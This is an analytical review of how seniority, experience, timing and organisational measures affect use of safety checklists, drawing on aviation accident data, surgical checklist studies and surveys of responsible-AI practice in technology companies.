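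Aviation investigators have used cockpit recordings and other evidence from crashes to try to establish what juniors actually do. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so each flies about half the time, but the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents (81%).

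Captains may take the controls when a flight is difficult. Investigators therefore excluded 22 accidents in which something such as bad weather might have made the captain more likely to be flying. The captain was still flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, the chance of a result at least that lopsided towards captains would have been:

(105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 ≈ 0.004

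The numerator counts the ways captains could have been flying in 13, 14 or all 15 of the accidents. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that junior pilots were afraid to speak. The NTSB drew no conclusion from it, partly because the first officer was flying in too few of the accidents to compare how the crews performed.

One possibility is that rank makes it harder for a first officer to correct a captain than the other way round. Another, which isn't about rank and could also be true, is that flying leaves captains with less attention for decisions. In a simulator experiment at NASA, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when the first officer was.

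Investigators also counted the times when one crew member made an error and another failed to notice it or speak up. They found 70 such failures in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers were responsible for 54 of them. That number overstates how timid first officers were, because monitoring was mostly their job on these flights.

People let errors in tactical decisions pass more often than procedural errors. Investigators recorded a failure to challenge for 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions (55%), such as a captain continuing an approach that he should have abandoned. They recorded one for only 11 of the 73 procedural errors (15%), such as leaving out a callout or a checklist.

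According to the NTSB, a first officer may worry that questioning a decision will seem like a challenge to the captain's authority. A forgotten switch is easier to mention because nobody can argue about it. It can also be hard to know when to object to something the captain hasn't done, since he may still have time to do it.

A checklist may help junior researchers raise concerns, because "We haven't done the biology evaluation" is easier to say to a superior than "I think you're wrong to release this model." The advantage shrinks when a checklist item calls for judgement. If the evaluation took place but seemed superficial, the junior researcher still has to question a superior's decision.

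Investigators usually could not tell whether a quiet crew member had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing, which limits what we can learn from the accident records. In one accident, the first officer was worried about running out of fuel but did not say so in time. In many others, the first officer may not have noticed anything wrong.

Rank is again hard to separate from experience. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the role, and in 11 of the 15 accidents with enough information to tell, the two pilots were on their first day together. A new first officer may stay quiet because he defers to the captain, because he is unsure what is normal, or because he does not yet know how this captain works.

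The 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people, shows the problem more directly. According to GAO's *Human Factors* (1997), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the wind suddenly changed direction, the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order, and the first officer did not question it. Airlines teach crews to question such orders as part of crew resource management, which is training in how to communicate and use one another's help. GAO found about 15 major-airline accidents between 1983 and 1995 in which pilots had not applied this training correctly.

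Using rank too weakly can also be dangerous. In 1990, an airliner in Detroit taxied onto an active runway in poor visibility and another aircraft hit it. Investigators blamed the crash partly on the pilots of the first aircraft, who had virtually swapped roles. Juniors need to be able to object, but a crew also needs someone to take responsibility for decisions.

An organisation can try to solve the problem by giving juniors the power to stop work. The World Health Organization's guidelines, as Tan and colleagues quote them, give this power to whoever runs the surgical checklist, who should stop the team from moving on until each step is satisfactory. The guidelines warn that this may irritate colleagues and advise hospitals to choose the person carefully.

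Written authority to enforce a checklist may not be enough. At one of the British hospitals that Aveling and colleagues visited, a theatre practitioner said staff had to make reluctant surgeons stop and do the checklist. The practitioner believed that professional registration required it, and senior colleagues were ready to help. A nurse at the African hospital who followed the same written instruction could still have been taking a serious personal risk.

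### Whether rank changes the person or the team

Higher-ranking people don't clearly follow rules better themselves. In Seoul, specialists washed their hands on 59.6% of the occasions that required it, and residents on 51.8%. When Shim and colleagues counted only washing with the correct six-step technique, the rates were 25.8% for specialists and 26.8% for residents. The specialists also had more experience, so their eight-point lead in overall handwashing may have little to do with authority.

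The Chicago results point slightly the other way. The highest-ranking person in a room had lower odds of washing their hands than someone who entered alone (odds ratio 0.6), but Lankford and colleagues could not rule out chance. Doctors and nurses in *Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines* were more definite, though they were giving impressions of their colleagues rather than measurements. They reported that attending physicians were the least compliant staff and that older consultants tended to be the worst of the doctors.

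Senior staff don't seem to value hand hygiene more than their colleagues do. *Infection prevention knowledge and perceptions*, a survey of Finnish intensive-care staff, found no difference between managers and other staff in how important they thought it was.

The differences between teams are larger and more consistent. In Dombecki and colleagues' study, compliance was 42 points higher in groups whose leader complied, and in the teams that Relias Media describes, it was 23 points higher. The available evidence suggests that rank affects a team's compliance more than the senior person's own, and that it can either raise or lower the team's compliance.

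A rough calculation shows what this could mean in practice. Suppose a leader works with five juniors who do 71% of their checks when the leader complies and 29% when the leader doesn't. If a leader who never complied began to do so every time, each occasion would add one check by the leader and, on average, this many by the juniors:

5 × (0.71 − 0.29) = 2.1

This assumes that the leader's example causes the whole difference, which probably overstates its effect, since a heavy workload may lead both leaders and juniors to skip checks. If the example causes only half the difference, the juniors would still add about as many checks as the leader.

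## What raises or lowers checklist use at every level of seniority

A nurse in her first month and a surgeon with thirty years' experience can both miss a check that comes at a bad moment, and both may stop paying attention to an item that never applies to their patients. These problems affect a whole team, so comparing them with any effect of seniority helps show how large that effect is. If moving a check by ten minutes raises compliance more than giving it to a senior person would, it makes sense to move the check first.

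### How staff explain the checks they skip

*Barriers and facilitators associated with the implementation of surgical safety checklists* (Paterson, McKie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies in which operating-theatre staff talked about the checklist. Resistance from senior surgeons was the main barrier, but staff also had many complaints about the checklist itself.

The most common of these was duplication. Hospitals often added the checklist to their own forms, so staff checked the same thing two or three times. Some staff found the wording unclear or the items irrelevant. In one Canadian study, a participant said people always asked about antibiotics, although the team never used them in its operations. An interviewee in England worried that if the answer to a question was "no" in 999 cases out of 1,000, a team would expect "no" and could miss the one "yes".

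Other explanations were working conditions, such as long operating lists, ringing phones and confusion about who should start the checklist. Some teams skipped it in emergencies.

These interviews show which explanations staff give, but not how many omissions each one causes. A surgeon who dislikes being interrupted may complain about duplication instead because it sounds more respectable. Some explanations may also be mistaken. Paterson and colleagues cite studies that found the checklist did not delay the day's operations, though many staff believed it did.

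A duplicate item can be worth keeping, because the second check is useful when the first one fails. In *Surgical checklists*, O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013) asked staff at an Irish hospital about other barriers to checklist use. Two comments were about too much repetition and three were about too little.

### Designing a list around known failures

Degani and Wiener, whose cockpit observations showed how checklists protect crews, also proposed eleven guidelines for designing them. Most are responses to a particular way in which a check can fail:

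| Guideline | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Answer with the actual setting, not "checked" or "set" | Answering without looking |
| Touch or point to each control | Seeing what you expect to see |
| Split a long list into shorter ones | Skipping an item (some lists had 76) |
| Follow the layout of the cockpit | Losing your place |
| Fit the order to the work of fuellers, cabin crew and ground staff | Putting an item off and forgetting it |
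| Put the most critical items first | Losing them to an interruption |
| Repeat the few critical items that may need resetting | Taking off with an outdated setting |
| End with a spoken "checklist complete" | Believing that an unfinished list is finished |
| Finish critical lists early and leave slack around them | Having no time to fix a mistake |
| Warn crews about schedule pressure | Treating the list as less important than punctuality |

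One crew in Denver found during the preflight checklist that nobody had fuelled the aircraft yet. They put the item off, carried on with the list and noticed the missing fuel about ten minutes after takeoff. The pilot who reported this said fuel was not on board by the end of the checklist on about 75% of the company's departures from Denver. Crews therefore usually reached the fuel item before they could confirm it, and even a very experienced crew would have had to remember to come back to it.

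Good wording alone may not ensure that people check an item. Before Delta Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, a crew member called out "flaps" and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". He stated the settings, as the first guideline recommends, but the flaps were not extended. Investigators found that he had replied in less than a second, which left little time to look. People can recite a number as automatically as they say "checked", but it is harder to touch a lever without noticing its position.

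The guidelines can also conflict. A checklist that follows the cockpit layout may put a critical item near the end, and in most such cases Degani and Wiener would move the item to the start. They based their advice on observation, incident reports and earlier research, and did not measure experimentally how many omissions each guideline would prevent.

### Checks that come at a bad time

O'Connor and colleagues' survey of 41 surgeons, 33 anaesthetists and 33 nurses gives an example of how timing can affect one profession more than others. Surgeons and anaesthetists agreed almost equally that the checklist improved safety and teamwork, averaging 4.46 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But anaesthetists scored lower on whether they had started the checklist or intended to (3.28, against 4.10 for surgeons). They were also less likely to think staff at the hospital used it properly.

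The researchers attributed the anaesthetists' lower engagement to timing. Teams generally did the main checks once the patient was unconscious, when the anaesthetist was often still busy with the patient's airway. All the written comments about bad timing came from anaesthetists. O'Connor and colleagues suggested doing the checks before giving the anaesthetic, which would sometimes let the patient take part.

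Their explanation is plausible, but the survey measured attitudes, and more than half of the staff did not reply. Some anaesthetists may have thought that starting the checklist was someone else's job. If timing is the problem, seniority probably helps only a little, because a consultant may manage an airway with less effort than a trainee but still has to do it at that moment.

The end of an operation is another busy time. *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out* (Tully, Ng and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that teams perform the sign-out worst of the checklist's parts because it coincides with this heavy workload.

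An interruption can also make someone miss a check. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet because the wing tanks were empty, although the centre tank still held enough fuel for the rest of the flight. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet. The first officer had done the climb checklist alone, as the airline's procedure required. He paused partway through to retract the flaps and change radio frequency, and later thought he might have left the centre tank's pumps off. He was new to the aircraft and had misunderstood what the captain wanted, so inexperience probably played a part, but the procedure also assigned nobody else to check the pumps.

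Managers can create time pressure for everyone below them. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing more than 180 people. An operations manager had written in a memo that ships should leave 15 minutes early and that staff should put pressure on the first officer if he seemed slow. The company's ships had already sailed with their doors open several times.

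### Fitting the checklist into existing work

At a hospital in Queensland, Australia, the anaesthetic, surgical and nursing staff often couldn't gather for every part of the checklist. Two nurses did the sign-in checks at different times, and the anaesthetist joined in when possible. Teams covered up to 70% of the time-out items, but observers never saw a sign-out.

*Using normalisation process theory to evaluate the implementation of a complex intervention* (Gillespie, Harbeck and colleagues, 2018) describes how the hospital changed the process in 2015. Under the new process, one nurse did the sign-in checks and passed the information to colleagues in the theatre. A nurse or surgeon led the time-out, and a nurse led the sign-out. Six months later, about 60% of the staff who answered a survey question on the new method said it was a normal part of their work.

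The survey is weak evidence that staff did more checks, because it recorded only their opinions. Just 59 of 150 people replied, and none of the 11 doctors among them was a surgeon.

Researchers in Auckland, New Zealand, observed 100 operations at each of two neighbouring hospitals that had introduced the checklist in different ways. Hospital 1 had adopted it under a research protocol, as one of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, and nurses led every part. Hospital 2 had introduced it independently, combined it with existing practice and shared the lead among anaesthetic, surgical and nursing staff. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, report how often teams did each part:

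| Part of the checklist | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 96% | 31% |
| Time-out | 99% | 48% |
| Sign-out | 22% | 9% |

Hospital 1 did each part of the checklist more often, but at Hospital 2 at least two of the three professional groups more often took part in the sign-in and time-out. Sharing the lead may have helped people engage. Or perhaps only the keener teams at Hospital 2 did the checklist at all, which would make its engagement look better. With only two hospitals, Hannam and colleagues could not separate the effect of leadership from other differences, such as the research protocol.

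An overlapping group of researchers later tried to improve both compliance and engagement. In *A ‘paperless’ wall-mounted surgical safety checklist with migrated leadership can improve compliance*, Ong, Devcich and colleagues put the checklist on the wall and passed the lead from one profession to another. Both measures improved, but the researchers made the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

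Staff have differed on who should lead the checklist. In interviews for *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Elam, Louis and colleagues, 2022), a New Zealand anaesthetist said that having each profession lead one part had improved ownership and engagement. A New Zealand nurse worried that a student who saw a mistake would not interrupt a surgeon rushing through the time-out.

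### Training, reminders and feedback

The University Hospital of Split, in Croatia, made its checklist forms more complete through three steps. In April 2024, the hospital's director stated in a letter that the checklist was mandatory. In August, quality department staff met each department head and head nurse to repeat the message. In December, they reviewed each department's results during its annual audit. The hospital offered extra training at every step.

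*Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,437 checklist forms from planned operations. On average, staff filled in 78% of the items before receiving a letter, 86% after it, 92% after meetings and 95% after an audit. Completion of the sign-out section rose from 70% to 88%. Departments that started far behind, such as ear, nose and throat surgery, largely caught up.

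These figures measure completion, not how much the checks themselves improved. Staff could answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so a form could be complete even if it showed that the team had skipped a step. Completion of the section listing the surgical team rose from 71% to 100% immediately after the director's letter. A nurse could usually fill in that section without asking anyone, which made it the easiest part to improve.

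*Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance* (Mohammed, Abobakr and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-week campaign at Omdurman Teaching Hospital in Sudan. The campaign consisted of a seminar, posters, printed reminders and instructions from the head of department. Observers watched 50 operations before the campaign and 50 after it.

| What the team did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
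| Sign-in | 60% | 86% |
| Time-out | 52% | 80% |
| Sign-out | 30% | 88% |
| Read the sign-out aloud | 0% | 12% |

These are large changes, and the mix of emergency and planned operations was the same in both periods. But even after the campaign, most teams did the sign-out without reading it aloud, so colleagues had less chance to hear and correct mistakes. When Mohammed and colleagues interviewed 20 staff, 90% mentioned a lack of awareness or training, and 75% said that nobody was clearly responsible for starting the checklist. The campaign addressed the first problem more directly than the second.

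Like the 2009 checklist study, both of these before-and-after studies lacked a control group, so they can't show that the interventions caused the rise. Staff in Split had been using the new checklist for only two months when the first period began, so they may have improved by getting used to the form. Hospitals also tend to act when their figures look unusually bad, and such periods are often followed by better ones even without any intervention. Staff in Omdurman did not know about the first round of observations, but the campaign may have made them suspect they were being watched during the second.

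It is also hard to tell which part of a campaign worked. In Omdurman, the head of department's instructions may have mattered more than the seminar. In Split, the steps came one after another, so an improvement after the meetings could be a delayed effect of the letter. A stepped-wedge trial like the one in Norway would deal with some of these problems.

Improvements can also fade. O'Connor and colleagues cite a French hospital where checklist use fell from 88% to 76% in the first year. A Brazilian hospital had more lasting success after it adapted the checklist, discussed the evidence with surgeons, and trained nurses and gave them more authority. According to *Quality improvement strategy to enhance compliance with the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, time-out compliance there began at 26% and then varied between 60% and 90% during 26 months of monitoring.

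Training helps only if people don't already know what to do. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* reports that surgical staff in Zhongshan, China, scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out at a rate of only 45%. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Still, the survey linked lower use to late-night shifts and weak supervision, which a lecture wouldn't change.

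### Rules, warnings and technical blocks

Managers can also enforce a checklist. Staff in Paterson and colleagues' review said that clear policies, rewards and disciplinary action had helped. The threat of fines may explain why time-outs were complete at one Chinese hospital, but punishment can also encourage people to tick boxes without doing the checks. Degani and Wiener advised airlines not to use checklists to settle discipline problems, and warned that nobody can force a captain to use one.

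Machines can catch some mistakes that people miss. Boeing left items off the normal checklist for its 757 if the aircraft's computer already monitored them. Some airlines still made their crews check these items because they didn't want to rely entirely on the computer. They had some reason for caution, since a faulty component caused the takeoff warning on Delta Flight 1141 to fail, and maintenance crews had accidentally disabled warning systems on other aircraft.

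A warning still depends on someone responding to it, whereas a technical block makes the next step impossible until a condition is met. The throttle mechanism on the Gulfstream that crashed at Bedford should have done this while the controls were locked. A working block stops a chief pilot and a new recruit alike, but the Bedford crash shows that people need to test these blocks.

A block's effectiveness also depends on what it can detect. The Gulfstream's mechanism responded to the gust lock itself, whereas an electronic form that won't close until every box is filled checks only that the boxes are filled. An AI company could similarly program its release software to block any model without a biology test result on file. That would stop people from forgetting the test, but not from doing it badly. If executives can override the block, seniority again affects compliance.

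### Organisations compared with individuals

The differences between hospitals, and within one hospital over time, are mostly larger than the few measured differences between grades:

| Groups compared | What researchers measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of five British hospitals | Attempted the time-out | 58 points |
| Two Auckland hospitals | Did the time-out | 51 points |
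| Omdurman before and after its campaign | Did the time-out | 28 points |
| Split before and after its three steps | Filled in the time-out items | 17 points |
| Specialists and residents in Seoul | Washed their hands | 8 points |
| High-hour and low-hour pilots at Airline A | Checklist use, as graded by check captains | Not significant |

This comparison is rough because it mixes hand washing with checklists, and because Airline A had few low-hour pilots. The gap between the best and worst of five hospitals will also usually be larger than the gap between two averages, even if hospitals matter no more than grades do.

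It is better to compare differences between hospitals and differences between surgical specialties within one study, as the British observers did. They detected no effect of specialty, but researchers in Colorado found differences between specialties, so the British result may not hold everywhere.

O'Connor and colleagues compared profession with seniority among surgeons and anaesthetists. Consultants were more likely than junior doctors to have started the checklist or to intend to. Seniority made no significant difference on the survey's other scales, such as support for the checklist. The published test statistics give a rough idea of how much of the variation in starting the checklist each factor accounted for:

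Profession: 8.50 / (8.50 + 74) ≈ 10%

Seniority: 4.72 / (4.72 + 74) ≈ 6%

Neither factor explains much, and the two figures are too close, in such a small survey, to say confidently that profession matters more.

A hospital's overall compliance also limits how much seniority can matter there. Suppose senior surgeons lead half the operations at each Auckland hospital and junior surgeons lead the rest. At Hospital 1, where teams did the time-out 99% of the time, the two groups could differ by at most two points (100% and 98%). At Hospital 2, where teams did it 48% of the time, they could differ by as much as 96 points (96% and zero), though the real gap may be tiny. A study of seniority at a very compliant hospital could therefore find almost no difference, even if juniors would do much worse under weaker management.

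Individuals can also account for differences between hospitals. In Split, the first step was a letter from the hospital's director. Senior people can affect compliance by setting an example and by deciding when checks happen, who leads them and how much time staff have.

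## What studies of software and AI teams show

Researchers have often asked people in technology companies how they try to make AI systems safe and fair, but have rarely watched them do it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", a broad term covering fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar concerns. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

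Most of this literature relies on interviews, which can show why someone finds a check annoying or who tends to block it, but not how often or how faithfully people complete it. Direct observation, like that done by hospital researchers in operating theatres, would give better data on compliance.

The review doesn't treat seniority as a theme either. It lists regulation, company policy, local culture and demographics as influences on how aware people are of responsible AI. Its closest evidence on the effect of gaining experience is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Regardless of their experience with responsible AI, the practitioners thought in 2023 that people took AI ethics more seriously than before. They had all gained three years of experience by then, but attitudes across the industry had also changed, so experience may not be the reason.

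The people who approve releases are among the least studied. Deng and colleagues note that studies have concentrated on machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and user-experience researchers, and they call for more work on executives, product managers and legal staff. They also call for studies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where development is faster and the stakes are higher.

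### Fairness checklists and what followed

In an early study of checklists for AI teams, Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed lists of fairness checks with practitioners. According to Deng and colleagues, AI teams rarely used such checklists in their daily work at that time. Teams usually tested for fairness because one employee pushed for it or outsiders had already complained about a biased product. Practitioners also worried that the checks would become box-ticking without enough time and staff.

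Four years later, a study also led by Madaio found that data scientists and product managers rewrote checklist items to suit their products and built them into their existing tools. This is encouraging because general-purpose checklists often need a lot of adaptation to be useful. A fairness check for a lending model, for instance, has to reflect lending law. But people who can rewrite a checklist can also remove its most inconvenient items, so it matters who has the authority to change it.

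Other recent studies in the review describe companies turning voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation. If these accounts are typical, compliance depends less than it used to on whether a team includes a determined advocate. They may not be, because the earlier and later studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies. Companies with good processes also have more reason to let researchers in.

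### Experience and reported practice

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports the most direct test of experience, a survey of 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. About three-quarters of them had helped to develop AI systems. Respondents used five-point scales to rate their familiarity with nine ethics principles, such as privacy and accountability, and eight governance initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act. Those who had developed AI also rated, on a five-point scale, how often they considered ethics in their work.

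The researchers sorted experience of AI development into four bands, from one or two years to more than ten. They then estimated how much each answer changed from one band to the next, allowing for differences between professional roles:

| What the researchers tried to predict | What else they held constant | Change per band of experience | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with ethics principles | Nothing else | +0.182 | 0.001 |
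| Familiarity with ethics principles | Familiarity with governance initiatives, and whether the person develops AI | +0.074 | 0.101 |
| How often the person considers ethics | Familiarity with principles and with initiatives | +0.019 | 0.735 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if experience made no difference. According to the first row, someone with more than ten years of experience scores about 0.55 points higher on familiarity than someone with one or two years. The third row shows almost no effect of experience on practice, and Baldwin and colleagues conclude that more experience does not necessarily lead people to consider ethics more often.

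The third row, however, could understate any effect of experience, because it compares people who already know the rules equally well. If experience makes people more careful, it presumably does so partly by teaching them the rules.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the whole effect. Each band of experience goes with 0.182 points more familiarity with principles and, judging by the difference between the first two rows, about 0.26 points more familiarity with initiatives. One extra point of familiarity with principles goes with considering ethics 0.296 points more often, and one extra point of familiarity with initiatives goes with 0.238. Adding the direct effect gives:

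0.019 + (0.182 × 0.296) + (0.26 × 0.238) ≈ 0.13

The difference between the lowest and highest bands comes to about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. That would be a modest advantage for veterans, but it may not be real. The estimate assumes that knowing the rules makes people consider ethics, but people who already care about ethics may be more likely to read up on the AI Act. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, which would make any two answers look related.

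The survey probably provides little information about beginners. The researchers sought people with more than two years of work experience on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and people with at least two years in AI on online forums. "Considering ethics" is also much vaguer than completing a required test before a release, and people may consider ethics quite often without ever completing such a test.

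Baldwin and colleagues describe an earlier study by Pant and colleagues, with 100 participants, that also found that more experienced people were more aware of AI ethics. Physicians showed the opposite pattern, doing worse on knowledge the longer they had practised. One possible reason for the difference is that most of the rules for AI are so new that hardly anybody learned an outdated version at university. Another is that many of the physicians answered questions with right and wrong answers, while the AI practitioners rated their own familiarity, and experienced people may be more confident when they rate themselves.

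Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, compared AI practitioners by how many projects they had deployed, a rough measure of experience. They found no statistically significant differences by number of projects, gender or education, only by company size. But they had just 34 participants, too few to rule out quite large effects. For example, if 11 of 17 experienced participants had used a particular safeguard, compared with 6 of 17 others, the gap of 29 percentage points would not have been significant on the test they used.

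### Awareness and action

People can know about a danger and still do little about it. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86 and examined 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

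Nearly all the survey respondents (97%) thought it was very or extremely important to check the data used to adapt a model for unsafe content. The researchers also asked how much priority they gave to various safety practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"):

| Practice | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Ensuring the quality of data | 3.25 |
| Following security practices | 3.24 |
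| Testing the model's safety | 3.07 |
| Building a set of safety tests | 3.01 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 2.86 |

These scores aren't terrible, and they can't be compared directly with the importance ratings, which used a different scale. The interviews show the gap between awareness and action better. Only three of the 18 developers described examining a dataset's contents to understand the risks at the start of a project, and only five described looking into what was known about the model. Fourteen tested their models for safety, but the tests ranged from automated evaluations with human review to asking the model a few randomly chosen questions. All fourteen could honestly tick a box marked "safety testing", so a record of completion would hide most of the difference in how thoroughly they tested.

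Developers also seemed to pay less attention to what users might do with their software. Of the eight concerns in the survey, they rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important, although it still averaged 4.21 out of 5. Such use contributed to 31% of the incidents in the database. Developers also gave safety testing a lower priority for misuse than for the model's own behavior (2.94 against 3.22). The database can't show how common each problem is, because it depends on what people notice and report. But it suggests that developers may leave out important tests because they are thinking about other dangers.

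Gao and colleagues asked respondents about their experience, but their main results combine all experience levels. The sample allows little comparison between levels anyway, because only about five of the 86 respondents (6%) had worked with deep learning for more than ten years.

Some people do a check without the expertise it needs. More than 120 of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training for responsible-AI work. In one, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behavior. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then chose results that made the model look fair.

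Both mistakes can happen even when no one skips a step. A company that assigns a fairness check to its most senior engineer may be choosing someone who has never learned how to do one.

### Managers, developers and testers

Rank is harder to find in these surveys than experience, because most of them record people's roles. Among the people who had developed AI in Baldwin and colleagues' survey, these shares said they considered ethics in their work at least occasionally:

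| Role | Share |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance and IT maintenance | 92.3% |
| Security and privacy | 91.7% |
| Managers and executives | 91.5% |
| Researchers and ethicists | 90.0% |
| Developers and data scientists | 85.4% |
| Requirements analysts | 75.0% |

Managers were more familiar with the principles and initiatives than people in any other role, but they did not report considering ethics more often than testers or security staff. The order of the top few roles means little, because the top two groups had at most 20 and 13 members. The "managers" also ranged in rank from project managers to chief executives.

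Differences between roles accounted for 2.9% of the variation in familiarity with ethics principles, but 15.5% of the variation in how often people considered ethics. Baldwin and colleagues take this as a sign that the norms of a role affect behavior more than they affect knowledge, which is plausible, since a tester's job is to look for faults. The finding also suggests that a company could change how often someone thinks about a check by making it part of their job, without promoting them or waiting for them to gain experience.

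North Americans were more familiar than others with every governance initiative except the EU's AI Act, which Europeans knew best. The link between experience and familiarity with ethics principles did not vary detectably by region.

When the researchers asked managers who was responsible for making sure people followed AI ethics principles, 64% named the development team and 64% named upper management (they could choose more than one answer). Only 52% said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics.

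A few of the survey's answers suggest that a formal requirement can achieve little. Many academic venues ask for an ethics statement with each research paper. One AI researcher admitted to lying in these statements by repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk, and called the section an annoyance. Statements like these meet the requirement, but writing them involves no check. The survey also asked three AI ethicists when they evaluated systems for ethical problems. They chose project milestones or the aftermath of an incident, and none chose the time before deployment. Three people can't represent a profession, but one would expect ethicists to be involved before a release.

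### Company policy and the fourteenfold claim

The most useful evidence about leadership comes from Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and decide much of what gets done first, and surveyed 303 people who work in product management. Survey respondents reported which responsible-AI practices they had adopted in using generative AI. Of these respondents, 46.9% had considered data privacy and taken steps to protect it, 25.4% had audited AI tools, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing or red teaming. About a fifth had adopted none of the listed practices.

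These respondents worked in fields such as manufacturing, retail and finance as well as information technology, and nearly a quarter described their role as product marketing. Many may only have used AI tools or added them to other products. The 14.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often frontier AI companies test their models.

Smith and colleagues then compared people whose workplaces had certain conditions with people whose workplaces did not. The size of the association depended on the practice:

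| Condition at the workplace | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders committed to responsible AI | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Stated responsible-AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

The paper's abstract describes the largest of these results as making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". That is a misreading of an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 3% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031, and multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 0.447 for people with a policy. Converting that back into a share gives:

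0.447 / (1 + 0.447) ≈ 31%

People with a policy would be about ten times as likely to do the testing. The multiple shrinks as the starting share rises, even though the odds ratio stays the same:

| Share without a policy | Share with a policy | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 10 |
| 14% | 70% | 5 |
| 50% | 94% | 1.9 |

The 3% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. If about 40% of respondents had a policy, shares of 31% among them and 3% among the rest would give an overall figure close to the survey's 14.2%.

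Even a tenfold difference would be very large, but it wouldn't show that writing a policy makes people test their systems. A company that has decided to do adversarial testing may write a policy as part of the same plan, as Smith and colleagues suggest. Leaders who care about safety might also introduce both.

The respondent's own seniority is another possible explanation. The analysis allowed for the size of the company and its industry, but it had no term for how senior the respondent was. Senior people may be more likely both to know that a policy exists and to take part in testing, which would link the two even if the policy had no effect. An invented example shows how this could happen. Imagine 100 senior and 100 junior people at companies that all have the same, completely useless policy:

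| | Know about the policy | Do adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 80% | 30% |
| Juniors | 20% | 5% |

Suppose also that, within each group, knowing about the policy makes no difference to testing. Of the 100 people who know about it, 24 seniors and one junior do the testing, for a total of 25. Of the 100 who don't, six seniors and four juniors do, for a total of ten. The odds ratio is:

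(25 / 75) / (10 / 90) = 3

A survey could therefore report an odds ratio of 3 for a policy that did nothing. Seniority would need an extreme effect to produce the ratio of 14.44 this way, but it could plausibly account for some of the smaller results, including those for leadership. The survey also can't show whether senior product managers comply better than junior ones, because it didn't include a question about job level, which would have been easy to add.

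### Who believes they can stop a release

Of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed, 40% were product managers, 36% were senior product managers and 24% were directors. Earlier research had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethics specialists said they had to convince product managers before anything could change. But the product managers in these interviews mostly thought their job was to uphold standards that came from above, and that higher managers or specialist teams made the important ethical decisions.

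One interviewee, whom the researchers call Peter, said that so many teams reviewed a product before launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved it already. If every team thinks this way, a product can pass through all of them without anyone examining it. Developers can similarly rely on other companies. Eight of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on their model suppliers to have followed good safety practice.

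Smith and colleagues ask where this chain ends, if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their own managers do. Their survey gives one reason why people might pass a decision upwards. The most common difficulty, which 77% of respondents reported, was a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. (The exact figure is doubtful, because 27% said they had no difficulties, so some people must have ticked both answers.)

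Someone at any level can read a model's documentation or keep private data out of a chatbot. Audits and adversarial testing need staff, tools and time, which someone more senior usually has to approve. In the survey, clear incentives were associated with all the practices that need more resources, but not with protecting data privacy or documenting datasets and models. This fits the idea that people can take some precautions on their own initiative, while others depend on what the company rewards.

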